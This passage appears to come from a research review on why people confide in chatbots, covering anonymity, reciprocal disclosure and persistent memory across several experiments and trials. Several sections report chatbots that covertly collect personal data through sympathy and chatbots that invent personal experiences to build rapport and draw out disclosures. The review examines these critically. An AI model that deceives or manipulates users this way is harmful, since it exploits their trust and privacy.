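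The experiments disagree on whether fear of judgment or a feeling of anonymity matters more. Gratch and colleagues' participants were less afraid when they thought no human was listening, even though everyone had been promised anonymity, which suggests that judgment matters more. In the Tilburg experiment, people feared judgment less with the chatbot but disclosed nothing more intimate to it. Those who felt more anonymous did disclose more intimate things, which suggests that anonymity matters more, but the experimenters didn't assign that feeling, so other differences between participants could be responsible. The main concern may also vary from person to person. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may fear a doctor's reaction, while someone with an expired visa is more likely to fear being identified.

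### Would memory remove the advantage?

None of these experiments varied memory, though another trial compared chatbots that remembered users with ones that didn't. They can still suggest how memory is likely to affect disclosure, which depends on which feeling leads people to tell machines more.

Of the conditions that encourage people to confide in machines, anonymity is the most vulnerable to persistent memory. Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys in their analysis because earlier research indicated that people who could be identified disclosed no more on a computer than on paper. If the same is true of conversation, an assistant that builds up a record under the user's name should lose the advantage that anonymity gave it. Most assistants already require an account, so a careful user would not have felt anonymous even without memory. Memory mainly makes the lack of anonymity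 harder for other users to overlook.

The feeling of not being judged could hold up better when an assistant has memory. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the answer later. Apparently, a person's immediate reaction inhibits them more than the existence of a record. An assistant that stores an admission without mentioning it is a little like the envelope, but if it brings the admission up later, it is more like an interviewer who opens the envelope and reads the answer back.

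Even then, Dana may not feel judged if she thinks that a program has no opinion of her. But memory gives her an impression to maintain. She can ask an assistant without memory for help with late rent every month, as if for the first time. If the assistant remembers helping her draw up a budget, she might hesitate to admit that she has fallen behind again, because she would be contradicting her earlier account of herself, much as she would with a person.

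Perhaps people feel private with computers only because they don't think about where their answers go. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler described "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that responses "disappear" into the computer, and warned that this gave companies and researchers a cheap way to obtain sensitive information. If so, some of the frankness that memory might discourage was based on a mistake. Dana would tell an assistant less if it showed her what it had kept, but her decisions about what to share would be better informed.

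However, knowing about the record may not be enough to make people careful. Weisband and Kiesler suggested stronger warnings on computer forms but doubted that changing the wording would be enough. They pointed to a study in which computer scientists, who presumably knew what could happen to their answers, disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

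## Do people confide in machines that confide in them?

People tend to tell a chatbot somewhat more after it has told them something about itself, although the evidence is better that they share more feelings and give longer answers than that they reveal more facts. Reciprocity, rather than persistent memory, could therefore explain why people disclose more over time. But a chatbot's disclosures can also put people off, and they are often invented.

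### Social rules for computers

Researchers expected reciprocity to work with machines because people already treated computers a little like people in other ways. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, described in *Mobile Health Interventions*, a computer taught people some facts and tested them, and they then rated its performance. They rated it higher when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, as though they were being polite to it. In interviews afterwards, they denied this.

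In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". On this view, a question in ordinary language triggers a habit people learned with each other before they consider whether it makes sense with a computer, even though they don't believe the computer has feelings. People also tend to answer one confidence with another, so a computer might be able to trigger that habit too by confiding in them.

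Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested this by having a computer interview people about intimate matters, such as what they felt most guilty about. With some people, the computer made remarks about itself before asking its questions. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which the computer says it can run at up to 266 MHz, but most people's applications don't need that speed, so it "rarely gets used to its full potential". It then asks about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People disclosed more when the computer made such remarks than when it only asked the questions.

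People probably didn't take a remark about processor speed as a sign of trust, so the result fits better with the idea that people reciprocate out of obligation or convention. But a remark about unused potential may also have helped more simply, by giving people a moment to think and a hint about what might count as a disappointment.

Moon also found that the order of the questions affected how much people revealed. Themistocleous and colleagues tested this with 1,276 people and 18 questions on subjects such as drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions. People disclosed most when the invasive questions came late, although an earlier study had found the opposite. The order of questions can therefore deepen disclosure within a single conversation, without any memory of earlier ones.

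These habits may not be permanent. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors") points out that participants in the early 1990s used computers mainly for word processing and email. A computer that behaved socially was new to them. If the effect came from novelty, it may have worn off for desktop computers and could eventually wear off for chatbots.

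### Three weeks of small talk

Testing whether a machine's disclosures lead people to disclose more over time requires more than one session. Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, followed 47 university students in Japan who talked to a chatbot for about seven to ten minutes a day over three weeks. Each conversation began with questions about the student's day and mood, as in a journal. Every other day, the chatbot also asked two sensitive questions, such as ones about experiences of abuse or how the student would prefer to die. Students could skip any question.

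Two of the three groups also had small talk with the chatbot. It spoke about itself in fairly general terms with one group and disclosed deeper thoughts and feelings to the other. The chatbot disclosed nothing while asking the sensitive questions, so any effect of its disclosures on the answers had to carry over from the small talk.

Students wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions if their chatbot had disclosed deeply, and the shortest if it had disclosed nothing. They also expressed more feelings to either disclosing chatbot than to the chatbot without small talk. The groups were similar at first but diverged from the second week onwards, roughly as expected if reciprocity makes disclosure escalate. The groups did not differ significantly in how much factual information they gave.

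In the journal entries, by contrast, students wrote less after the first ten days and expressed fewer feelings towards the end than in the first week. Talking to the same chatbot every day was evidently not enough to deepen disclosure, and even the chatbot that disclosed deeply did not prevent this decline.

The design makes it hard to attribute the differences on sensitive questions to reciprocity alone. Students with a disclosing chatbot also talked with it more, and small talk of any kind might have made them more comfortable with it. The comparison between the two disclosing chatbots is cleaner because their small talk covered the same topics. In that comparison, deeper disclosure produced longer answers, but the difference in feelings was not statistically significant. With only about 16 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

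The interviews suggest that some students felt an obligation. One student whose chatbot had disclosed deeply said that "it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". Responsiveness also mattered to them. Without small talk, the chatbot mostly acknowledged an answer and moved on, which one student found slightly impolite. Another was disappointed that even the deeply disclosing chatbot gave no advice, and concluded that it didn't care what people shared.

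Feelings of intimacy towards the deeply disclosing chatbot rose from 4.93 to 5.87 on a seven-point scale between the first and third weeks. The other groups' smaller increases were not statistically significant, and trust did not rise significantly in any group. In a later phase, the chatbot brought a mental health professional, whom the students never met, into the conversations. Lee found that the students disclosed as deeply to the chatbot after sharing with the professional as they had before. This could help in a clinic, but it also means people may stay open with a chatbot even when they know someone else is involved.

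### Film lovers and exclamation marks

Liang and colleagues looked at whether users reciprocated a chatbot's disclosures from one remark to the next. They recruited 372 film lovers online for two conversations with their recommendation chatbot, about half an hour in total. One conversation was about films and the other about life during the Covid-19 pandemic. One version of the chatbot disclosed only facts about itself, a second added opinions, and a third added both opinions and feelings. A fourth began with facts and disclosed more deeply only after the user had.

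In the pandemic conversations, people wrote more when the chatbot made deeper remarks. Their replies averaged 9.7 words after a fact, 11.5 after an opinion and 12.4 after a feeling. The replies also became more personal, but most were still a level or two shallower than the chatbot's remark. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who want people to disclose more should make the chatbot's disclosures deeper than those they expect from users.

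Every version in the experiment included disclosure, so the experiment can compare kinds of disclosure but not disclosure with none. The analysis also pooled replies from different versions and sorted them by the remark immediately before each reply. The topic could therefore explain part of the difference, since some topics invite longer or more emotional answers.

The scoring of emotional disclosure was also generous. The software that classified the replies treated exclamation marks, emoji and words such as "wow" as signs of emotion. One of the paper's examples of an emotional reply is a user saying, with an exclamation mark, that they totally support online shopping. Some users may have copied the chatbot's lively tone without revealing much about themselves.

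Emotional disclosure also made people view the chatbot's recommendations more favourably. This gives companies a commercial reason to build a chatbot that confides, whether or not the user benefits from confiding in return.

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran the four-week trial that the 1-to-3 scoring guide for disclosures comes from. It was longer and much larger than Lee's study, but the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, not to chatbots that disclosed more or less. If users disclosed more in conversations where the chatbot also disclosed more, that would not show which was responding to the other.

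### Chatbots built to collect data

Someone who wants personal data could use a chatbot's friendliness to get it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat about whatever they liked with either an ordinary chatbot or one that also tried to collect personal details. Different versions of the second kind did this bluntly, after giving useful answers, or in a socially supportive way. The supportive chatbots expressed sympathy, accepted what people said and told short stories about other people's experiences. Participants learned the full purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data.

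The supportive chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. The blunt and useful chatbots collected even more, though they asked for details about as often as the supportive ones. But people considered the supportive chatbots less of a privacy risk than the blunt and useful ones, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones.

The blunt and useful chatbots may have collected less true information than the totals suggest, because people more often reported giving them false details. Zhan and colleagues compared what a sample of participants told the chatbots with what they had told the recruitment platform, and found 40 who had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a blunt or useful chatbot and only four to a supportive one.

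More than 90% of people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed some personal data, compared with 24% of those given a form inviting them to share it in exchange for a more personalised chat. A question in a conversation seems harder to ignore than a form.

This experiment is more useful as evidence about safety than about reciprocity in the strict sense. The supportive chatbots did several things at once and their stories were about others, so sympathy alone might have produced the same result. But if an assistant seems harmless because it is kind, people can't rely on their own sense of risk to notice when they are sharing too much.

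### When machine disclosure puts people off

Chatbots that talk about their feelings don't always become more appealing. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean students a short counselling session with an "AI counsellor" about stress, relationships and time management. Half saw a photograph of a woman and half saw a faceless robotic device. The counsellor presented the same difficulties as general facts, as an experience someone else had told it about, or as a painful experience of its own.

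With the robotic picture, the students' intimacy ratings averaged 3.25 out of 7 when the counsellor disclosed nothing and 4.21 when it recounted someone else's experience, but dropped from there when it claimed the experience as its own. With the photograph, ratings generally rose as the disclosures became deeper. Jang and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the idea that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike but recoil from those that are almost human.

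The students did not find the deeper disclosures more inappropriate. But with the robotic picture, the counsellor seemed less human when it talked about its own pain than about somebody else's, which partly explained the lower intimacy. Perhaps the students found it hard to believe that a machine with no face had felt pain.

This pattern warrants some caution because Jang and colleagues excluded 21 people from the group whose high ratings produce the peak, leaving 31. The group saw the robotic picture and heard someone else's experience, and the exclusions were made because an unusual number of its responses had arrived in a short time and looked different from the rest. The researchers also published an analysis that includes the excluded responses, so readers can check how much the exclusion mattered.

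The session also can't show whether people would have disclosed less, because the students answered by clicking on prepared replies. People can dislike a machine without withholding information from it. Zhan and colleagues' participants gave plenty of details to blunt chatbots that they considered risky, though many of the details were false.

Jang and colleagues describe other failures. In one study, a chatbot's deep disclosures did not make people feel closer to it, and its humanlike emotions unsettled some of them. Another study found that disclosure without emotional support was counterproductive for reducing stress. In experiments with a robot, returning a disclosure could increase or reduce liking, depending on how intimate the exchange was.

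Lee's students became closer to a chatbot that disclosed deeply, so depth alone doesn't explain these failures. Time may be part of the explanation, since they had three weeks to get used to the chatbot, whereas the counsellor in Jang and colleagues' experiment spoke of its pain at a first meeting. Lee's students also knew that the chatbot was modelled on a real counsellor's background, which may have made its stories easier to accept.

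### Experiences that never happened

Liang and colleagues' chatbot told users that good films relaxed it after a long day's work, though it had no job and had never watched a film. Such a remark is harmless enough on its own, but a system that recounts experiences it hasn't had is telling people something false, often to make them feel closer to it or share more.

Language models can now invent personal histories to suit each user. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that first asked people about a work or career worry. It then generated five characters who had been through something similar, and the user picked one to talk to. An illustrative reply begins "I remember feeling overwhelmed at my own job a few years ago" and then recommends short walks outdoors.

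Among the 170 people in the analysis, those who talked to a tailored character reported more rapport than those whose chatbot had no character. Ratings for a chatbot that made brief, generic remarks about its feelings generally fell in between. Oh and colleagues measured how people felt about the conversation, not how much they disclosed, so it is unclear whether a matching life story draws out more information.

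Designers can reply that nobody is deceived if everyone knows the character is artificial, just as readers of a novel know its narrator doesn't exist. Lee describes some support for this in an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues. Some virtual counsellors told stories from human lives as their own, and others told them about a third person. People knew from the start that the counsellor was virtual. They seemed more engaged by the first-person stories and did not report feeling that the counsellor was dishonest.

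The problem with this defence is that knowing what the assistant is may not help users much. If Nass and Moon are right, people follow social rules with computers even though they know what a computer is. A notice at the start of the conversation would then address a false belief that most users never had. Users would still feel pressure to answer a confidence with one of their own, a pressure that readers of a novel don't face.

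The exchange with an assistant is also unequal. When Dana's colleague talks about her own divorce, both women have something to lose if the other gossips. An assistant that invents a divorce risks nothing, but Dana's answer is true and may stay in its memory. Persistent memory could also make the invented story more persuasive, since the assistant could keep it consistent for months and refer back to it.

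Invented experiences can mislead people about a machine's advice as well as about the machine. The character in Oh and colleagues' example says that the walks helped with its own stress, which sounds like testimony from someone who tried them. Walking may be good advice, but that claim isn't based on anyone's experience. A similar claim about a medicine or an investment would be more worrying.

Developers can test whether a model makes such claims. Kwok and colleagues used AnthroBench, a benchmark that covers claims to be a person and other humanlike behaviour, to test models' replies at different points in a conversation. This is sensible because a model that behaves well in the opening exchange may not do so after the user has confided in it.

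A chatbot can encourage disclosure without inventing a past. Moon's computer made remarks about its own hardware, which a computer can describe truthfully. An assistant could also share other people's experiences if they are real and it says where they come from. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the robotic counsellor did best with a story about someone else, though the researchers had made that story up too.

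An assistant could also explain why it is asking. Themistocleous and colleagues found that people disclosed more when a question came with a reason. This seems the most respectful option, but that depends on the reason. In an earlier example they cite, a questionnaire states that people should see a doctor at least once a year, then asks when the person last did. The person learns why check-ups matter, but not who will see the answer or how long it will be kept.

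## Do people disclose more to an assistant that remembers?

People probably disclose a little more to an assistant that remembers them, but the evidence is limited. In the largest randomised trial, people whose assistant had persistent memory made slightly more statements about themselves than people whose assistant started afresh each day, but they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. People who have used a chatbot for months often describe a much stronger effect, but some of it may come from getting used to the chatbot, which can happen whether or not it remembers them.

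### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The first kept nothing between conversations, the second received a summary of earlier ones, and the third received a profile drawn from a questionnaire about the person's life, values and personality. Everyone had filled in this questionnaire, which typically took 26 minutes, so the groups differed in what the assistant knew but not in what people had told the researchers.

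On five consecutive days, participants talked to their assistant for 15 to 20 minutes about an assigned topic, such as someone who drained their energy or a difficult conversation they needed to have. They didn't learn which assistant they had until the trial ended. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first day, 999 finished all five, and dropout rates were similar across the three groups. The analysis covers 992 of those 999.

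The researchers decided in advance to measure disclosure by questionnaire. People rated each day how deep and intimate the conversation had been, and their ratings rose by 0.11 points a day without memory and by 0.15 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.10. A separate questionnaire about overall disclosure showed no difference either.

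A difference did appear when a language model counted the disclosures in the transcripts. The number of disclosures per conversation rose by 0.25 a day with memory and by 0.16 a day without it (p = 0.011). The five-day average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052).

Akbulut and colleagues estimate that disclosure grew faster in the memory group by 0.08 standard deviations per day, which adds up to about 0.4 extra disclosures per conversation between the first day and the fifth. The group without memory gained about 0.6 over the same period. On these estimates, about three fifths of the memory group's growth would have happened without memory.

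People mainly shared more opinions and personal experiences, and the researchers report no similar increase in sharing feelings. Many of the extra disclosures may have been too minor for people to notice.

The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers did not preregister the count as an outcome, and they did not correct the growth figure for the many other comparisons they made.

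Besides memory, the groups' assistants also differed in their instructions. The two personalised assistants were instructed to avoid generic replies, and the published version of their instructions also includes matching the user's tone and emotional intensity. The published instructions for the assistant without memory include neither. The wording seems to have mattered, because users in the memory group were already less inclined to take their assistant's advice on the first day, when it had nothing to remember yet. Still, instructions that stay the same every day would more naturally produce a constant gap in disclosure than a growing one, so memory is the more likely cause of the faster growth.

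The group with the questionnaire profile helps separate the effect of an assistant remembering past conversations from the effect of it having information about the user. These participants found their assistant about as personalised as the memory group did, and it had a lot of information about them from the first day. They shared somewhat more personal experiences than the group without memory, but their total number of disclosures didn't differ significantly from either other group's. The trial found no clear difference between memory and a profile. A profile may still invite less disclosure because it doesn't continue the previous day's conversation, but the trial can't confirm this.

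Closeness doesn't seem to explain the extra disclosures. People felt closer to all three assistants as the days went by, but average closeness was almost the same with memory (4.18) as without it (4.16). If memory had increased disclosure by making the assistant feel more like a friend, closeness should have been higher with memory.

An earlier trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues (2025) found some sign of such a change. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the trial mainly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and, secondarily, its access to earlier chats. This access made people see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool and made them readier to believe that AI is conscious, but it did not make the chatbot more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health. People often confide in friends, but their summary includes no result for disclosure, so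 the trial is only indirect evidence.

### Telling people about the memory

The DeepMind assistant had instructions to hide its memory, so people could notice it only from how well the replies fitted them. Commercial assistants often announce theirs, which might make people more careful about what they disclose.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots in a study of 127 people. One introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember the conversation and get to know the user. The other called itself a friendly stranger that would forget everything. Both asked the same questions. Each person talked to just one of the chatbots, in two conversations a day apart that usually lasted only a few minutes. One conversation was about hobbies and the other about loneliness and broken relationships,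 in random order.

The order of topics changed the result. When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people felt less comfortable disclosing to the companion (5.20 out of 7) than to the stranger (5.92). When they had talked about hobbies first, the gap shrank to 5.87 against 6.04 and was no longer significant. Those who discussed hobbies first also enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77) and were keener to keep using it. One of them said that starting with "safe/easy" subjects such as books had helped them open up.

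This fits both the idea that people confide in strangers they will never meet again and the idea that they open up gradually to those they know. An assistant's promise to remember may seem intrusive if it starts with someone's loneliness, but welcome once the two have talked about films. For a general-purpose assistant, this suggests that the effect of memory depends on what a user brings up first, which the developer usually can't control.

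People's writing showed no evidence that a promise to remember makes them disclose more. They wrote an average of 71 words to the companion and 84 to the stranger, a difference that may be due to chance. On loneliness, the averages were 73 and 86, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 30 words fewer with the companion to 3 words more. When writing to the companion, some people described their relationships only vaguely or left out names, which a word count would miss.

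The experiment can't isolate the effect of memory, because the chatbots also described the relationship differently. The stranger told people that forgetting would help it stay free of judgment, while the companion said that remembering would bring them closer. The promise to forget was only partly true, because the researchers kept both groups' messages to count the words, although they did not read them. People were therefore reacting to what they believed about the chatbot's memory.

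An earlier experiment kept the relationship the same and changed only how openly the chatbot used what people had told it. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version quoted their answers from the week before, another paraphrased them, and a third referred to the last conversation only in general terms. All participants knew that the researchers stored their answers, so the versions differed only in what the chatbot mentioned.

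People found the chatbots that repeated their answers more engaged and more intelligent. People whom the chatbot quoted verbatim worried more that it was collecting too much about them than those who heard only general references, although privacy worries were low in every group. Answer length did not differ between the groups.

Interviews with 15 participants suggest why. With the vague version, one person kept their sentences simple because they doubted the chatbot would understand anything longer, and another felt their answers didn't matter to it. With the version that quoted them, one person found it "unnerving" to see their own words again. Average disclosure may barely change if some people share more because they feel heard while others share less because they feel recorded.

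One participant was also embarrassed when the chatbot brought up how rarely they flossed. But flossing isn't a very sensitive subject, and the chatbot asked only a few scripted questions, which left little opportunity to disclose anything else. This experiment might therefore have missed an effect that would appear in a freer conversation.

### Feeling remembered

An assistant can use its memory without the user noticing, and a user may feel remembered for reasons largely unrelated to what the assistant has stored. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied the feeling of being remembered in 24 university students. The students spoke English for about five minutes a day over ten days with a voice agent that had memory. After each session they rated, among other things, how comfortable they felt discussing a wide range of subjects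 and personal matters, and how well the agent remembered and understood them.

Students' comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. When students felt more remembered in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing in the next, with each extra point of perceived memory associated with 0.165 more points of comfort (p = 0.001). The analysis compared each student's sessions with one another, so stable differences between students, such as talkativeness, can't explain the link. It also controlled for how comfortable the student already was and for the general upward trend.

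Feeling remembered came before the later comfort but may not have caused it. Every student had an agent with memory, and the researchers did not vary how well the memory worked. For example, a student who has an unusually good conversation on Tuesday may feel that the agent remembers her well and be more relaxed on Wednesday, even if memory contributed nothing to either.

Students felt more remembered after sessions that they had enjoyed more or in which the agent had seemed more familiar. Sumida and colleagues conclude that perceived memory partly reflects how the relationship is going. Their measure of feeling remembered also combined two questions, whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student. Feeling understood is closer to responsiveness, which people can experience in a first conversation.

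Perceived memory also stayed flat over the ten sessions while comfort with disclosure rose, so a growing sense of being remembered can't explain the average rise. A steady sense of being remembered might still add a little comfort each day.

Finally, students may feel more comfortable without disclosing more. Sumida and colleagues used a language model to label disclosures in the transcripts, but they used these labels to predict sudden changes in the ratings. They did not test whether students revealed more after feeling remembered.

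In the interviews, some students did say that the agent's memory helped. One called it a "springboard" for longer conversations. Another had told the agent about a cat. After the agent forgot the cat's name and repeated its questions, the student gave up on the relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. People may come to expect an agent to remember once it has done so, and a lapse could then reduce disclosure more than successful recall increases it.

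### Weekly calls about old pains

The logs of CareCall's weekly calls in South Korea show a larger difference in behaviour than any of the experiments, but the comparison is less reliable. Jo and colleagues compared 576 calls to 66 people whose chatbot had memory with 676 calls to 81 people whose chatbot did not, all from each person's first ten weeks. Although there were fewer calls with memory, they contained 342 detailed disclosures about health problems, compared with 182 in the calls without it. They also contained about twice as many detailed disclosures about medical care, 183 compared with 91.

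In the transcripts, for example, a man whose chatbot had no memory mentioned back surgery and chronic leg pain on his first call. The chatbot kept asking whether he had any discomfort, and he kept answering that his back and legs hurt. A woman whose chatbot had memory said at first that she had pain all over and that it was hard to describe. Two calls later, the chatbot asked about the insomnia she had mentioned, and she said she had had it for about 15 years and her medication no longer worked. By the tenth call, she had also said she needed a joint replacement but it was too expensive.

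Memory did not increase disclosure on every subject. People whose chatbot had memory gave fewer basic answers about sleep and fewer details about physical activity. A call could include at most 15 exchanges, so exchanges about a sore leg, for example, left fewer for other subjects. In this case memory may have made disclosure more detailed but not broader, partly because the designers had told the chatbot to prioritize health.

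Jo and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. The groups lived in different municipalities. The calls without memory took place in spring 2022, and those with memory that autumn and winter. ChatGPT came out during the later period, which may have changed what people expected of a chatbot.

A bigger problem is that the researchers removed 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never mentioned anything from their earlier calls. A chatbot has less to bring up with people who say little, so those who remained were probably more talkative to begin with. The researchers could not apply the same filter to the group without memory.

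A similar problem affects the result that looks most like escalation. Within the memory group, Jo and colleagues report 7.7% more detailed disclosures per call for each additional reference to an earlier conversation. But talkative people prompt more of these references, and the number also grows with every call, so either talkativeness or getting used to the calls could produce the same pattern. They also found that the number of earlier calls made no clear difference to most kinds of disclosure, which is some evidence that getting used to the calls isn't the explanation.

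Jo and colleagues also counted repeated information as disclosure. This makes sense for health monitoring, since a public official needs to know that someone's leg still hurts, but repeats add almost nothing to the record.

The researchers interviewed nine people who used CareCall with memory. The chatbot's questions about their health led one man to disclose more and another to disclose less. The first had answered mostly yes or no until it asked about his pills and his doctor, and then began to give details. The second thought the questions about his blood pressure medication were too personal and usually avoided them by saying "I'm doing alright". A third wanted the chatbot to pretend it didn't know he had been ill.

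### Months with a companion

People who use chatbots for company describe a larger role for memory than researchers found in the trials. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Many had started by sharing basic information and became more personal over time. They said the chatbot's memory, emotional tone and constant presence made them feel heard, and some had shared more than they intended.

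Several of these users were more worried that the company would lose their conversations than that it would know too much about them. One feared losing conversations with a companion they had grown fond of. For people like this, the record is part of what they value in the relationship, which gives them a reason to keep adding to it.

One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which they described as a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity. Chiu and Foote's participants attributed this kind of difference to memory as well as personality. Their accounts can't isolate the effect of memory, because a companion app that remembers also flirts, sympathises and has a name and a face. This participant might still be more careful with ChatGPT even if it remembered just as much.

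Even among companion users, disclosure doesn't simply deepen. One participant shared only "medium range" secrets, and others kept back their full names or photographs. In a separate study, 28 people reported every two weeks for twelve weeks on how their relationships with chatbots were developing. They discussed a wide range of topics with the chatbots, but the range could shrink as the relationship matured. The depth of their disclosure developed in at least four ways, depending on what they felt they gained or risked. Some also found it intimate to talk about everyday activities or made-up stories, which an outside observer might not count as disclosure.

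This makes it risky to describe any one path as typical. If Dana talked to an assistant every evening for a year, she might tell it steadily more, or she might tell it a great deal in the first month and then mostly discuss her shifts.

### The user remembers too

People remember their earlier conversations with an assistant even if it has no persistent memory. They know how it responded last time, how to phrase a request and whether anything bad happened after they told it something private. This could make them disclose more over time.

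The DeepMind trial supports this explanation. People in all three groups came to see their assistant as more competent and useful, and reported deeper conversations. They also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI. Their agreement that this is acceptable rose by an average of 0.74 points, a larger shift than in their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from chatbots. Memory had no detectable effect on this increase. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated use accounted for more of the changes than personalisation did.

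The 2025 experiment by Cox and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Comfort with disclosure rose from 5.79 to 6.08 between the first and second conversations with the chatbot that said it would forget, but did not rise significantly with the one that said it would remember. Perceived closeness increased with both. People can evidently become more comfortable with a chatbot after one conversation of a few minutes, even if it claims not to know them.

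People who return to an assistant don't always disclose more, however. In Lee's study, the students' journal entries got shorter over time, perhaps because they became bored or ran out of things to say about their mood. Getting used to an assistant can remove a reason for caution, but people may still disclose less if they have little to say.

The topics may also explain some of what looks like the effect of returning. The DeepMind list begins with a blueprint for a healthy relationship, then moves to a person who drains the participant's energy, and then to a time when somebody hurt them. If everyone followed this order, the conversations would probably have become more personal even with a new assistant every day, as they did when Aron and colleagues gave strangers steadily more personal questions. This would affect the growth within each group but not the comparison between groups, since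 all of them had the same topics.

Researchers could separate the effect of returning to an assistant from the effect of being remembered by making two comparisons. They would first compare people on their fifth day of talking to an assistant with newcomers discussing the same topic. Any difference would come from having used the assistant before. They would then compare returning users whose assistant remembers them with those whose assistant doesn't, to show what being remembered adds. The DeepMind trial made only the second comparison, so it provides more evidence about the effect of memory than about the effect of returning.

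Memory could also change how often people return. One CareCall user sometimes put off errands to be home for the weekly call, partly because the chatbot remembered his health problems. If memory made Dana open her assistant four times a week instead of twice, she could disclose twice as much without being more open in any one conversation. The DeepMind trial couldn't detect this, because everyone in the analysis had exactly five sessions and the researchers paid them to attend.

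The evidence that memory brings people back is mixed. In the experiment with the companion and the stranger, people were keener to continue with the companion, but only if they had discussed hobbies first. In the flossing study, Cox and colleagues found that whether a chatbot repeated people's words made no difference to how much they wanted to keep using it. Participants in these studies were paid or phoned, so none of the results shows whether people would come back on their own.

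### Why the interviews suggest a larger effect

The DeepMind trial deserves more weight than the interviews on whether memory causes disclosure. People who say that memory made them open up can't know what they would have told the same chatbot without it. They may credit memory when they had grown used to the chatbot, which is usually harder to notice. Interviews with current or recent users also tend to miss people who disliked being remembered and quit early.

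But the two kinds of evidence may conflict less than they seem to, because an average can hide a strong effect on a few people. If one person in ten made three extra disclosures per conversation and the other nine made no extra ones, the average would rise by 0.3, which is the difference between the groups with and without memory in the DeepMind trial. The published averages can't show whether this happened. Interviews with people who have grown attached to a companion would be a good way to find those strongly affected, but not to estimate how many there are.

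The assistants also used memory differently. CareCall asked about a particular leg or prescription, which invites a specific answer. The DeepMind assistant had to use remembered details in its advice without drawing attention to them. Openly following up on earlier disclosures may well draw out more, though the flossing study found no such effect on the length of people's answers.

Assigned topics probably hid part of any effect on breadth. The DeepMind participants had to discuss their relationships every day, and the assistant had instructions to help them work on that day's topic. Dana could bring her assistant whatever problem came next, but participants in the trial couldn't disclose more by choosing to bring up a new part of their lives, which is how breadth would normally grow.

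The topics could also have made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. People who ask for advice about a friend who hurt them have to talk about themselves, and a summary of yesterday's conversation about boundaries is likely to be relevant. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to fix spreadsheets may give it almost nothing personal to remember.

Five days is a short time for judging escalation. The growth in the memory group's lead has to slow at some point, because a year at the same rate would produce an absurd 35 or so extra disclosures per conversation, but the trial ended too early to show when. The growth might have stopped in the second week, or continued long enough to produce the changes that companion users describe. Simulated users can complete dozens of sessions quickly, as they did for Kaneko and colleagues, but they can't show whether real people would become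 more trusting, more careful or bored over the same number of conversations.

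## How does using memory draw out more information?

When an assistant consults its memory, its replies often include things it already knows or guesses about the user. The user confirms them, adds to them or lets them stand, and the assistant then stores a summary of the conversation. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, the final record was more revealing when the assistant read its stored summaries than when it stored them without reading them. The simulations ran for 80 sessions, far more than any of the human trials, and the researchers could alter individual replies to see what followed. However, a language model played the users, which is the simulations' main weakness.

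### Eighty sessions

Each of the 300 simulated users had 24 attributes taken from one real respondent to the 2024 American Community Survey, which gave them realistic combinations of attributes such as income and occupation. The researchers selected respondents so that uncommon answers, such as not being a citizen, were more frequent than in the population.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. For each user, it received their attributes, details of the people they lived with, and a summary of what they had said in earlier sessions. It had written a request for each session in advance, on subjects such as money, health and travel. The users made the same requests in both conditions. A session ended when the user had what they needed or after ten exchanges.

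Four models played the assistant. Two were commercial (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra), and two were free for anyone to download (DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). Their instructions were to help, ask for clarification when necessary and be concise. The instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged seeking personal details.

In the leakage score, the weight of each attribute depends on how closely it is related to the others:

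wₐ = qₐ / Σ_c q_c, where qₐ = 1 / (1 + Σ_b rₐ_b)

The sum over c covers all 24 attributes, and the sum over b covers all except a. The term rₐ_b measures how closely attributes a and b are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). If two attributes determined each other but were unrelated to the rest, each would have a q of 1/2, so together they would count as one.

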